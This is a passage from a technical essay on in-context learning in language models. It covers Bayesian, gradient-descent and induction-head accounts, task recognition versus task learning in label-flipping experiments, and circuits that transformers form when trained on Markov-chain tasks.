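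Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects refute exact Bayesian prediction for exchangeable data, and measure how many extra bits of loss per prediction a model has compared with a Bayesian predictor. After 256 examples, the extra loss for two Qwen2.5 models was only 0.011 to 0.020 bits when predicting one of two symbols, and 0.022 to 0.039 bits with four symbols. Before scoring, the researchers mixed 1% of uniform guessing into the models' probabilities. On regression, the smaller model's extra loss was higher, at 0.131 bits after 100 examples with one input variable and 0.318 with two.

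Almost any sensible method predicts symbols well after 256 examples, so short contexts are a better test. In short contexts, the models' predictions were closer to Bayesian predictions than to the raw frequencies in the context. But that is an easy test to pass, because raw frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. The result is good evidence that the models leave some probability for unseen symbols, as a Bayesian would, but weaker evidence about how they do it.

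### Prompting and steering as changes to one belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply the sum of log odds to a language model. They combine examples in the prompt with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. To find the vector, they average the activations over inputs that show the trait and subtract the average over inputs that don't.

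Their proposal is that examples add evidence for a concept, while steering changes its prior. With *N* examples and steering strength *m*:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here *b* is the log prior odds without steering, and *a*, γ and α are also fitted to the data. Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the odds become even at N = 36, since √36 = 6. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, they become even at N = 16. Moderate steering can therefore greatly change the number of examples needed to switch the model's behavior.

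They tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would say a given statement, with answers that fit a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. The correlation between the predicted and actual number of examples at which the persona took over was 0.97.

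This is impressive for a formula with four fitted numbers. It could have failed, for instance if steering had shifted the log odds less as examples accumulated. But a strict Bayesian who treats the examples as independent would weight them all equally, which means setting α = 0. Bigelow and colleagues allow α to differ from zero because earlier work had found that later examples count for less. A constant shift in the log odds could also come from a fixed amount of extra evidence rather than a changed prior, and any logistic regression on two inputs has the same additive form.

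The formula also fits individual responses less well than averages over many prompts. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, its effect broke down at high strengths, and in some models it had no clear effect.

### One prediction, three descriptions

Even if in-context learning were exactly Bayesian, that wouldn't by itself count against implicit gradient descent or induction heads. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes its physical parts. For a bird in flight, these would be the aerodynamics, the patterns of flapping and soaring, and the muscles and feathers.

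Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put Bayesian models at the computational level and induction heads at the implementation level. Gradient descent fits between them. On this reading, the Bayesian account describes what a network computes, the gradient-descent account describes the procedure it uses, and the induction-head account describes the parts that carry it out. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) warns against assuming that something like Bayes' rule operates inside a network just because its behavior agrees with Bayesian inference.

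Regression shows how closely the three can agree. Ridge regression has the solution

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of *X* are the example inputs and λ is the penalty on large weights. If the true weights come from a bell curve around zero with variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², then ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² gives exactly the Bayesian posterior average. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances. Each time, the penalty that best matched their trained transformer's predictions was the one that this formula requires.

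The two examples from the last section are x = (1, 0) with y = 2 and x = (0, 1) with y = −1, and the query is (1, 1). With equal variances, λ = 1, so ridge regression gives *w* = (1, −0.5) and predicts 0.5. One gradient step from zero at rate 0.5 gives the same *w* and the same prediction. An attention head that matches the query to the example inputs and copies their answers also outputs 0.5, because both inputs match equally well and it averages 2 and −1.

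| Examples and query | Ridge regression, penalty 1 | One gradient step, rate 0.5 | Matching and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1; query (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) → 2, three times; query (1, 0) | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |

The first two methods agree in more than this one example. Whenever the inputs are perpendicular and have length 1, ridge regression multiplies Σ yᵢxᵢ by 1/(1 + λ), while the gradient step multiplies it by the learning rate. If these two factors are equal, the methods make the same prediction for every query and every set of answers, so no behavioral test on such prompts could distinguish them. Copying is easier to detect because, with the same two examples and the query (1, 0), a sharply focused head returns 2, while the other two methods predict 1.

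All three methods give different predictions when one example is repeated three times. The gradient step adds up the three contributions and overshoots. Ridge regression treats the copies as repeated noisy measurements of the same thing, so its prediction gets closer to 2 with each copy.

But the gradient step fails here only because it is a single step. If we add the same penalty to the loss and take repeated, smaller steps at rate 0.1, the first component of *w* goes through 0.6, 0.96 and 1.18 and settles at 1.5, so gradient descent then computes the Bayesian prediction.

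### One network, described three ways

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) presents a case where all three descriptions fit the same network. In the task, each token depends on one of the last few tokens, and each sequence has its own hidden tendencies to use the token one back, two back and so on. The network has to estimate these tendencies from the context, but it can store a table of which token tends to follow which in its weights, because that table is the same for all sequences.

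They gave explicit weights for three attention layers:

1. At each position, the first layer works out how responsible each earlier token is for the current one. If the table gives the current token a probability of 0.8 after the token one back and 0.2 after the token two back, the responsibilities are 0.8 and 0.2.
2. The second layer averages these responsibilities over the sequence.
3. The third layer turns the averages into attention weights, which serve as the estimated tendencies, and uses them to combine the table's predictions.

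This amounts to one step of mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent suited to quantities that must add up to one. D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that, with the right learning rate, the step matches the Bayesian estimate to first order when the context provides little evidence. Three-layer transformers trained from scratch made similar predictions and had similar attention patterns.

On long sequences, the single step and the Bayesian estimate diverge. A few more steps bring them much closer, but running the procedure to the end makes the match worse again, because it finds the single best-fitting set of tendencies rather than the average over all plausible ones. So the two descriptions are compatible but not interchangeable. We can use the Bayesian one to identify what the network is approximating and the procedure to predict where it will go wrong.

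Induction heads fit the same pattern. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), a network had the attention pattern of an induction circuit at the stage when it predicted from pair counts. The circuit does the counting, and its output approaches the Bayesian estimate as the context grows.

The Bayesian description can also help predict which parts a network needs. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, compared deep and shallow networks that could extract the same total amount of information from the context. If the regression weights are drawn from a normal distribution, the result of one measurement doesn't affect which measurement is best to make next, so a single layer can do as well as several. If the weights instead follow the branches of a tree, a deep network can find the main branch first and look only there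 in later layers. In theory the deep network should do better in this case, and experiments with trained networks confirmed this.

### What counts as a second mechanism

When "Bayesian inference" and "gradient descent" both describe the same network, they are two descriptions of one mechanism, so they can't serve as the two mechanisms in Kim's argument. Much of the apparent variety in the literature on in-context learning is therefore not evidence of multiple realization.

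Some of the variety is real. A network that takes gradient steps and one that uses Newton's method are different realizers even if both reach the ridge solution, and so are the two induction circuits. Precise versions of the accounts can also conflict. A network can't both take exactly one gradient step at rate 0.5 and give the exact Bayesian answer to the prompt with three copies. Placing the accounts at different levels doesn't remove that contradiction, and only a test on suitable prompts can settle which, if either, is true of a given network.

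Where different realizers approximate the same posterior average, some findings should carry over between them. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's error into two parts:

error = gap from the Bayesian predictor + posterior variance

The second part depends on the task and the context but not on the model. In the regression example with both variances equal to 1, the variance of the first component of *w* after *n* copies of (1, 0) is 1/(n + 1), or 0.25 after three. No learner, whether a transformer, an LSTM or anything else, can estimate that component with a lower average squared error on tasks drawn from that prior. In Block's terms, this limit and the hedging that comes with it are design properties. We should expect realization properties, such as the LSTM's bias towards recent examples, to appear in the gap from the Bayesian predictor.

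### Whether the description fits too much

One could object that this unity means little, because we can describe almost anything as Bayesian. Falck and colleagues cite Bruno de Finetti's theorem that, under mild conditions, any predictor for exchangeable data is equivalent to Bayesian inference with some prior. A Bayesian description is even easier to construct without exchangeability. A language model's next-token probabilities define a probability for every whole text, and we can treat that distribution as the model's only hypothesis. Under this description, the model follows Bayes' rule perfectly without learning anything about which task it faces.

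The objection succeeds against the claim that in-context learners are Bayesian for some unspecified prior. That claim has the same weakness as the loss functions that Dherin and colleagues could construct for any series of weight changes. To make a stronger claim, researchers have to fix the prior before looking at the predictions. Akyürek and colleagues could do this because they had generated the tasks themselves. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) does the same with sequences, computing the exact Bayesian prediction after each token. It then tests whether these calculations predict the transformer's loss and its response when the researchers alter the source.

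Language models are harder because nobody knows their prior. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) chose a prior to use as a reference. They enumerated 86 million short programs in a tiny programming language, gave shorter programs more weight, and computed the exact posterior from examples of a program's behavior. Models answered up to 92% of the queries correctly. Yet of the 46 model set-ups with available probabilities, 45 were farther from the Bayesian reference than a predictor that treats 0, 1 and "end" as equally likely at every step. The models had no information about the chosen prior, so this may only mean that theirs is different.

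Ozelim and Zenil therefore also derived a limit that covers other priors. If a Bayesian gives the true program a prior weight of *p*, and the program fully determines the output, the total loss on that output can't exceed log₂(1/p) bits. In 86.7% of about 24,000 runs, the models lost more than 10 bits, so any prior that explains this must give the true program a weight below 1/1,024. A prior spread over many thousands of programs could easily do so, which means the result doesn't rule out Bayesian inference. But the limit is finite for any given prior, and a model that keeps losing bits on longer sequences will eventually exceed it.

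The training objective can also explain a match with Bayesian inference under the right prior. It rewards good prediction, and the posterior average is the best possible prediction for tasks drawn from the training distribution, so any network that trains well enough will approach it. The match is therefore poor evidence of a shared mechanism, but for the same reason we can expect it in systems that nobody has examined.

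The same reasoning can predict failures. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and others, who argued from the training objective that language models should do worse when the right answer is improbable text, even if the task fully determines that answer. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, its accuracy was 97% if the answer was 30 and 17% if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. The argument depends only on next-token prediction and the frequencies of the training text, so we should look for the same weakness in a recurrent model trained on that text.

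## Recognizing a known task and learning a new one

In the example of capitals and largest cities, the model had learned both tasks in training, and the prompt only had to show which one applied. For the rule that turns "cloud" into "d5", the model has to infer the rule from the prompt. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition, which is using the context to identify a task already learned in training, from task learning, which is using the context to infer an input-output rule that the weights don't store. If the two behave differently enough, "in-context learning" may name two kinds of thing even within a single model.

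### One prompt in three versions

Pan and colleagues separate the abilities by changing the labels in a prompt. For film reviews, the three versions might look like this:

```
review                        correct     random      symbols
A warm and funny film         positive    negative    1
Two hours I want back         negative    negative    0
The cast is superb            positive    positive    1
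I fell asleep twice           negative    positive    0
A joy from start to finish    ?           ?           ?
```

When the labels are random, the pairing of reviews with labels carries no information. But a model can still see film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", recognize the task, and apply what it knows about sentiment from training. Pan and colleagues define recognition by this indifference to the pairs. Under pure recognition, the prediction for a new input *x* depends only on which inputs and which labels appear:

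P(y | x, pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)) = P(y | x, inputs x₁, …, xₙ, labels y₁, …, yₙ)

The symbol version also omits any wording that describes the task and uses a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt. A model can then beat guessing only by using the pairs, so this version tests learning. With correct labels, both recognizing the task and learning it can contribute.

Neither altered version isolates its ability perfectly. A model that learns well from examples might detect that the labels are random and become less certain, so the random version would understate recognition. In the symbol version, the model still relies on its training to tell praise from complaint. Once it has recognized that the examples differ in sentiment, it only has to learn which of two symbols goes with which class, which is one bit of information. Pan and colleagues concede that this could count as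 an advanced form of recognition.

### Random labels, symbols and flipped labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) popularized the random-label test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using two ways of scoring answers for each model. Most prompts had 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 5 points or less for nearly all the models, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even with only wrong labels, the models did much better than with no examples. Other changes often lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted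 the label directly.

Min and colleagues took their results to suggest that language models don't learn new tasks at test time, if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels. They allowed that the models do learn in a broader sense, by adapting to the inputs, labels and format in the prompt.

Pan and colleagues then measured how the two abilities change with model size and the number of examples, using 16 classification datasets and three families of models. Even the smallest models scored above chance with random labels. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. But accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat with larger models and more examples. Accuracy with symbols rose with model size, and in the larger models it also rose with the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and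 OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct labels. Accuracy with symbols improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

If the examples label every positive review "negative" and every negative one "positive", recognizing the task favours the usual answer and learning from the examples favours the opposite. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, with 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the usual labels, so a low score means that the model followed the examples. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the actual drop was about 84% of the drop from a full reversal. Small models' accuracy fell only slightly, and even the largest GPT-3 model's fell only to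 chance.

Wei and colleagues also compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had further training on tasks phrased as instructions. This training made the models better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the smallest model. But it also made them rely more on what ordinary labels mean, so they were less likely to follow flipped labels.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) showed that accuracy alone understates much of the effect of labels. Kossen and colleagues recorded the probability that LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models gave to the correct label, for every number of examples that fit in the context. When a model given correctly labeled examples did better than guessing, randomizing the labels almost always lowered this probability, even when accuracy barely changed. The drop grew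 with the number of examples, and in the largest LLaMA-2 model it appeared on all nine tasks. Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 examples and smaller models, and hadn't measured probabilities. Kossen and colleagues also dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels.

They then asked models to identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task that could not have appeared in the models' training. Every LLaMA-2 model did better than chance. This is stronger evidence of learning than success with symbols, because the model had to discover both what separates the classes and which label belongs to each.

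In the same experiments, models learned flipped labels only to some extent. They remained less certain than with the usual labels, and the gap levelled off instead of closing. They learned the labels "A" and "B" about equally well whichever way the labels were assigned. When the researchers reversed the labels halfway through a prompt, the models favoured the more recent rule, even after seeing equal numbers of examples of both rules.

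### Newer models

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found that random labels still do little harm to accuracy in some newer small Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, with up to 8 billion parameters, but that identical labels do much more. When all eight examples had the label "cat", the models were right about descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, four models gave those words 42 to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. The examples evidently determine which answers are possible, even when the model could otherwise give a better one.

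A Bayesian learner can infer a good deal from varied nonsense labels about which words a prompt uses as answers. After eight such labels, a ninth is more probable than "dog" unless the prior excludes such tasks. The result with nonsense words can therefore fit the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, although Liu regards it as inconsistent with that account because such labels should be uninformative to a Bayesian. Another of Liu's results also fits a Bayesian description, since a single "dog" label rules out the task "always answer cat". When seven of the eight labels were "cat", Qwen3-8B labeled dogs correctly 42% of the time, and when all eight were, it never did.

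Other recent experiments show that models depend strongly on the pairs. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) tested five current models, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on predicting the properties of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Flipping the example labels hurt every model on every task. In 22 of the 25 model-task combinations, flipped labels were worse than no labeled examples, the reverse of what Min and colleagues had found for wrong labels. But a model may still fail to follow a reversed rule. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), in-context learning alone did badly on a navigation puzzle with "yes" and "no" swapped, and fine-tuning did much better.

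### Attention heads for each ability

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads behind each ability in six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They used seven classification datasets and eight examples per prompt. They define both abilities more narrowly than Pan and colleagues do. Recognition means finding the set of possible labels, and learning means picking the right label from that set.

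A language model has an output vector *u* for every token, and it scores a token by the dot product of *u* with the final activations. Let *a* be what a head writes at the end of the prompt, and let *Pa* be the part of *a* that lies in the space spanned by the labels' output vectors. The two scores are

recognition score = |Pa|

learning score = average over wrong labels w of a · (u_right − u_w), divided by |Pa|

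A head has a high recognition score if it writes strongly in the directions of the labels, whatever they are, and a high learning score if what it writes there favours the right label over the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues took the top 3% of heads on each score.

In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, the recognition heads were in layer 26 on average and the learning heads in layer 17. This surprising order fits the model's predictions, which begin to favour the right label over the wrong ones several layers before they favour the labels over all other words. The recognition heads attended more to the labels in the examples, and the learning heads to the query, the item the model has to classify.

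Disabling the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were one of the possible labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed with it. Disabling the learning heads reduced this share by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no rule to learn, disabling the learning heads had little effect. When they instead replaced the labels with numbers, disabling the recognition heads had little effect.

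They also added the heads' average outputs to the activations of a model that was given no examples. The recognition heads' outputs raised classification accuracy close to its level with examples, while the learning heads' outputs raised it much less. The learning heads helped more with writing film reviews with a given sentiment, a task with no short list of possible answers. But in the two Qwen models, both sets worked about equally well for classification, and in Yi-34B, adding the outputs made the reviews worse.

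Induction heads overlapped much more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for learning. Disabling the induction heads had about the same effect as disabling the recognition heads. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads contribute mainly by making the set of labels recognizable.

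However, the way they scored heads explains part of this result. They identified induction heads by their total attention to the labels in the examples, right or wrong. A head that copies all the labels will write strongly in the labels' directions, which is what the recognition score measures. Yin and Steinhardt excluded heads that also carry function vectors before disabling induction heads, and they saw little effect in larger models. The two studies may therefore be describing different heads.

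The learning score has a similar problem. It is divided by the recognition score, which makes it hard for one head to rank high on both. Suppose one head writes with strength 10 in the labels' directions and adds 5 to the right label's lead, while another writes with strength 1 and adds 0.9. The second head gets the higher learning score (0.9/1 = 0.9, against 5/10 = 0.5), although it does less for the right answer. The small overlap between the two sets of heads is therefore weak evidence that the abilities are separate, and the experiments that disabled heads are better evidence.

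It's also doubtful that the learning heads learn in Pan and colleagues' sense. Yang and colleagues identified these heads with prompts that used ordinary labels such as "positive". A head that detects praise in the query and favours "positive" may rely entirely on training, which Pan and colleagues would call recognition. The learning heads also varied from task to task. When one prompt combined naming capitals with naming antonyms, the heads' recognition scores for the two tasks had a rank correlation of 0.84, while their learning scores had a correlation of only 0.30. A general ability to learn new rules might be expected to use the same heads each time, so this variation looks more like stored knowledge of particular tasks. But disabling the learning heads still hurt performance when the labels were numbers. The heads may supply the class of the query, which a model needs whether the labels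 are familiar or new.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) comes closer to the original distinction. It examines three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using examples with labels such as "foo" and "bar". About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence, such as a complaint, into the position of the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the query with these stored classes and copy the labels that match. These upper heads are in effect induction heads that match classes instead of tokens, so a model can also learn a new task by matching and copying.

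When Gao and Gao used meaningful words as labels, the model's preference between the answers had two parts. The part that followed the examples ran through this circuit, and the part that followed the words' meaning ran outside it.

### The case for splitting

By Craver's criterion, in-context learning is worth splitting only if the two abilities follow different generalizations, and there is a good case that they do. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger models were better at task learning but not at task recognition. Extra examples also improved task learning in large models but did little for recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

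Accuracy with correct labels reflects both recognizing a known task and learning a new one. A finding based on it in a transformer could fail to hold in a recurrent network because the recurrent network had learned less about the task beforehand, even if both networks learn from examples in the same way. Pan and colleagues therefore urge researchers to report on the two abilities separately.

### One inference with two regimes

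Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, argue that recognition and learning both follow from a single Bayesian inference. They assume that the training tasks are linear regressions that fall into groups, each clustered around some weight vector. As examples arrive, Bayes' rule changes the probability pₘ of each group and moves its centre wₘ to fit the examples. The prediction for an input *x* is

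x · Σₘ pₘwₘ

The system retrieves a known task when the changes in the probabilities dominate, and learns a new one when the movement of the centres dominates.

A case with a single weight shows both. Suppose there are two equally probable groups, centred on w = 1 and w = −1, each with variance 0.04, and the noise in the answers has variance 1. The prompt's actual task is w = 0.5, and every example has input 1 and answer 0.5. After *n* examples, the centre of the first group has moved to (25 + 0.5n)/(25 + n), where 25 is 1/0.04.

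| Examples | Probability of the first group | Its centre | Predicted *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

After ten examples, the system has settled on the nearest known task, and its prediction is worse than after one example, when the average of the two groups happened to be close to the truth. Further examples correct the prediction, and how many are needed depends on the prior. If the variance within each group were 1 instead of 0.04, the prediction after ten examples would already be 0.49.

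Something similar happens in language models. Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 examples of a rule that differs from ordinary addition and scored its answers against both rules:

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, ordinary addition | 75.0% | 36.2% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
| Error rate, altered rule | 100.0% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

GPT-4 recognized addition from one or two examples and learned the altered rule when given more. The theory also predicts that random labels will do little harm at first and more as the number of examples grows. Min and colleagues had found no such harm with up to 32 examples. Lin and Lee tested more than 32, using models that accept longer prompts, and the error rate rose.

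This is a good reply to the part of the argument about the number of examples. If one equation predicts both when a system will rely on a known task and when it will depart from it, the two trends don't require two kinds of in-context learning. Separate circuits aren't an objection either, since different parts of a network can contribute to one inference. The two parts that Gao and Gao found even resemble the terms of the Bayesian sum, with the meaning of the words supplying the log prior odds and the examples supplying the evidence. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers some further support. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost to corrupted examples by replacing activations in only about 70 of 4,096 dimensions. This suggests a compact representation of the inferred task, but they used factual relations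 that the model probably knew from training, so a new task might not use the same dimensions.

The reply is weaker on model size. Lin and Lee assume a predictor that has reached the best possible training loss, so their equation doesn't describe how small and large models differ. An optimal predictor that gave new labels any prior probability would improve with more examples that use symbols as labels, but the small models of Pan and colleagues barely improved. The levelling off that Kossen and colleagues saw with flipped labels is also hard to explain this way, although their prompts may have been too short for the evidence to outweigh the prior. Priors that nearly exclude the new rule could explain these results, but an unmeasured prior can explain any failure to learn.

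There is good reason to separate recognizing a known task from learning a new one in claims about model size, but much less reason to do so in claims about the number of examples. Even for size, the boundary should be slightly different from the one Pan and colleagues drew, because attaching the label "foo" to a familiar class takes much less learning than telling two strangers' messages apart. A system that can do the first may be unable to do the second.

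## Two circuits for the same behaviour in one network

A language model's training text contains too many tasks to list, so researchers can rarely be sure whether the model has recognized a task or learned it from the prompt. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) avoided this problem by generating every task themselves. They could then identify the strategy a small transformer was using at each point in training and trace the circuit behind it.

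Each task was a Markov chain with ten states, defined by a table of the probabilities of moving between states. The researchers drew *K* such tables at random and kept them fixed. Each training sequence came from one of these *K* chains and was up to 256 states long, and the network had to predict each next state. To test whether it could generalize, the researchers used new chains drawn in the same way. The network had two layers, each with attention and an MLP, and its vectors had length 64.

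### Four ways to predict the next state

The network can memorize, by inferring which of the *K* training chains produced the sequence and using that chain's stored probabilities, or it can generalize, by estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either approach can use how often single states occur or how often one state follows another, which makes four strategies. Gibson and colleagues wrote down an ideal predictor for each. The two generalizing predictors count states or pairs in the sequence and add one imaginary observation of every outcome, like the best estimate in Edelman and colleagues' task. The two memorizing predictors average the stored tables, weighted by each chain's posterior probability, and differ only in whether they compute that probability from single states or from pairs.

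An example with two states and two training chains shows how much the four can differ. Suppose the first chain changes state 90% of the time and the second keeps the same state 90% of the time. The sequence so far is A B A B A.

| Predictor | Basis | Probability of B next |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing, single states | B is two of the five states | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| Generalizing, pairs | B followed both earlier As | 3/4 = 0.75 |
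| Memorizing, single states | Both chains visit A and B equally often, so the odds stay even | 0.50 |
| Memorizing, pairs | Four changes in a row favour the first chain by 6,561 to 1 | 0.90 |

If the first chain produced the sequence, the pair memorizer is already right. But if the sequence comes from a new chain that changes state 60% of the time, the pair memorizer will still settle on 0.90, while the pair generalizer will approach 0.60. With ten possible states and 128 training chains, the pair memorizer needed a sequence of about 100 states to approach its best performance, and the pair generalizer needed about 10,000 to match it. Memorizing therefore gives the lower loss on training sequences of 256 states.

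*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* had already reported that a transformer moves between these four strategies. Gibson and colleagues reproduced the result by measuring how far the network's predictions were from each ideal predictor's, weighting training chains and new ones equally. Early in training, the network was closest to the single-state generalizer, regardless of the number of training chains. With few chains, it then began memorizing, first using single states and then gradually pairs. With many, it switched abruptly to the pair generalizer. For numbers in between, it became a pair generalizer and later gradually shifted to memorizing.

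### Tracing the circuits

To find the mechanisms, Gibson and colleagues treated the network as a graph of 23 connections between its parts. For each connection, they replaced the vector passing along it with its average over a batch of 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections that mattered most, then disabled all the others at once to check that the remaining circuit still worked. They also tried adding and removing single connections, and made a few corrections as a result.

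The pair generalizer is a statistical induction head, the circuit that Edelman and colleagues found in a similar task. The trained circuit passes most of its information through the first MLP, which the simplest induction head doesn't need.

The pair memorizer has an encoder-pool-decoder structure:

1. The first attention layer copies each state's predecessor, as it does in an induction head. The first MLP then encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
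2. The second attention layer attends about equally to all positions, which pools the pairs into one average, φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
3. The second MLP decodes this summary. It takes φ and the current state and produces the stored transition probabilities.

The encoding in step 1 has to be nonlinear. If λ just added one vector for the earlier state and one for the later state, the sequences A B A B A B and A A A B B B would have the same average, because in both sequences A comes first in three of the five pairs and second in two. A nonlinear MLP can give "A then B" its own vector, so the average keeps information about order.

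Gibson and colleagues tested this account by moving the summary φ from one sequence to another. When a network reading a sequence from chain 1 received the summary of a sequence from chain 2, it predicted with chain 2's probabilities. They also trained simple decoders to read φ and found that it encodes which chain generated the sequence better than it encodes the observed transition frequencies.

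The memorizing circuit was traced in a network trained on 32 chains. In networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, the same circuit reproduced the network's behaviour much less well, and restoring performance took many more connections. Moving the summary still had the expected effect, so the general structure seems to hold. However, the simple three-step description is only reliable for small *K*.

### A race between circuits

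The induction head forms only if the network trains on more than about 94 chains. Gibson and colleagues explain this threshold by a race. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains to store, while the time needed to form an induction head hardly depends on their number. To see why the faster circuit wins outright, suppose the network mixes the predictions of two circuits *a* and *b*:

prediction = θ · a + (1 − θ) · b

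Whenever *a* gives the correct state a higher probability than *b* does, training increases θ. A larger θ gives *a* more influence on the loss, so *a*'s weights get larger updates and *b*'s get smaller ones. A small early lead therefore grows, even if the other circuit would have been better in the end. At 94 chains, 64 networks that differed only in their random starting weights fell into two groups, those that formed an induction head early and those that had not formed one after 50,000 training steps.

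Two interventions support this explanation. In the first, the researchers reduced the updates to the first layer's previous-state attention to a tenth of their usual size. This slows the formation of the induction head without changing what the network can compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. In the second, they gave the second MLP the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorization, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

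They also used a reduced network without MLPs to work out why the induction head forms so suddenly. The two numbers that matter in this network are how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state and how strongly the second layer looks for matches. Weak statistical regularities push both upwards from near zero, where training might otherwise get stuck because neither seems useful without the other. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous state helps a little even before any matching occurs. Once both numbers are large enough, they reinforce each other and the loss drops sharply.

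This theory predicts that the time to form the circuit grows as *N*/log *N*, where *N* is the sequence length. Experiments confirmed this in the reduced network and in some larger ones. The prediction failed with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing token positions that the main network also uses. With the AdamW optimizer and training on every position, the formation time hardly depended on length. Muşat and colleagues had derived a time proportional to *N*² for a different task. The time an induction head takes to form is evidently a realization property, and a formula for it may not hold even for another transformer with the same circuit.

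### Why generalization can fade

A network trained on somewhat more than 94 chains forms an induction head and predicts new chains well. But it can still lower its training loss by memorizing, and with enough further training it does. This overfitting makes it worse at predicting new chains, so its generalization is transient.

The more chains there are, the longer generalization lasts. Gibson and colleagues found that its duration fits

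duration ∝ (K₂ − K)⁻²

where K₂ is about 7,000. Halving the distance to K₂ makes generalization last four times as long, and at K₂ it should last forever. A separate estimate, from the declining share of chains that the network manages to memorize, gives about 5,000.

| Number of chains | After moderate training | After very long training |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorizes | Memorizes |
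| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalizes | Memorizes |
| Above about 7,000 | Generalizes | Generalizes |

The last row is an extrapolation, because a network that hasn't yet memorized its training chains might do so later. The proposed reason for the limit is that the network can't store and retrieve that many tables. To investigate this, the researchers built a minimal model with only the encoder, the average and the decoder. Adding a second hidden layer to the encoder made little difference, but adding one to the decoder raised the number of chains at which memorizing stopped being worthwhile from roughly 100 to between 1,000 and 10,000. The main difficulty seems to be retrieving the right probabilities, and identifying the chain is comparatively easy.

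### A second route to generalization

So far, the two main circuits are not a case of multiple realization, because they carry out different functions. Given a long enough context, they make the same predictions on sequences from training chains, but only the induction head correctly predicts sequences from new chains.

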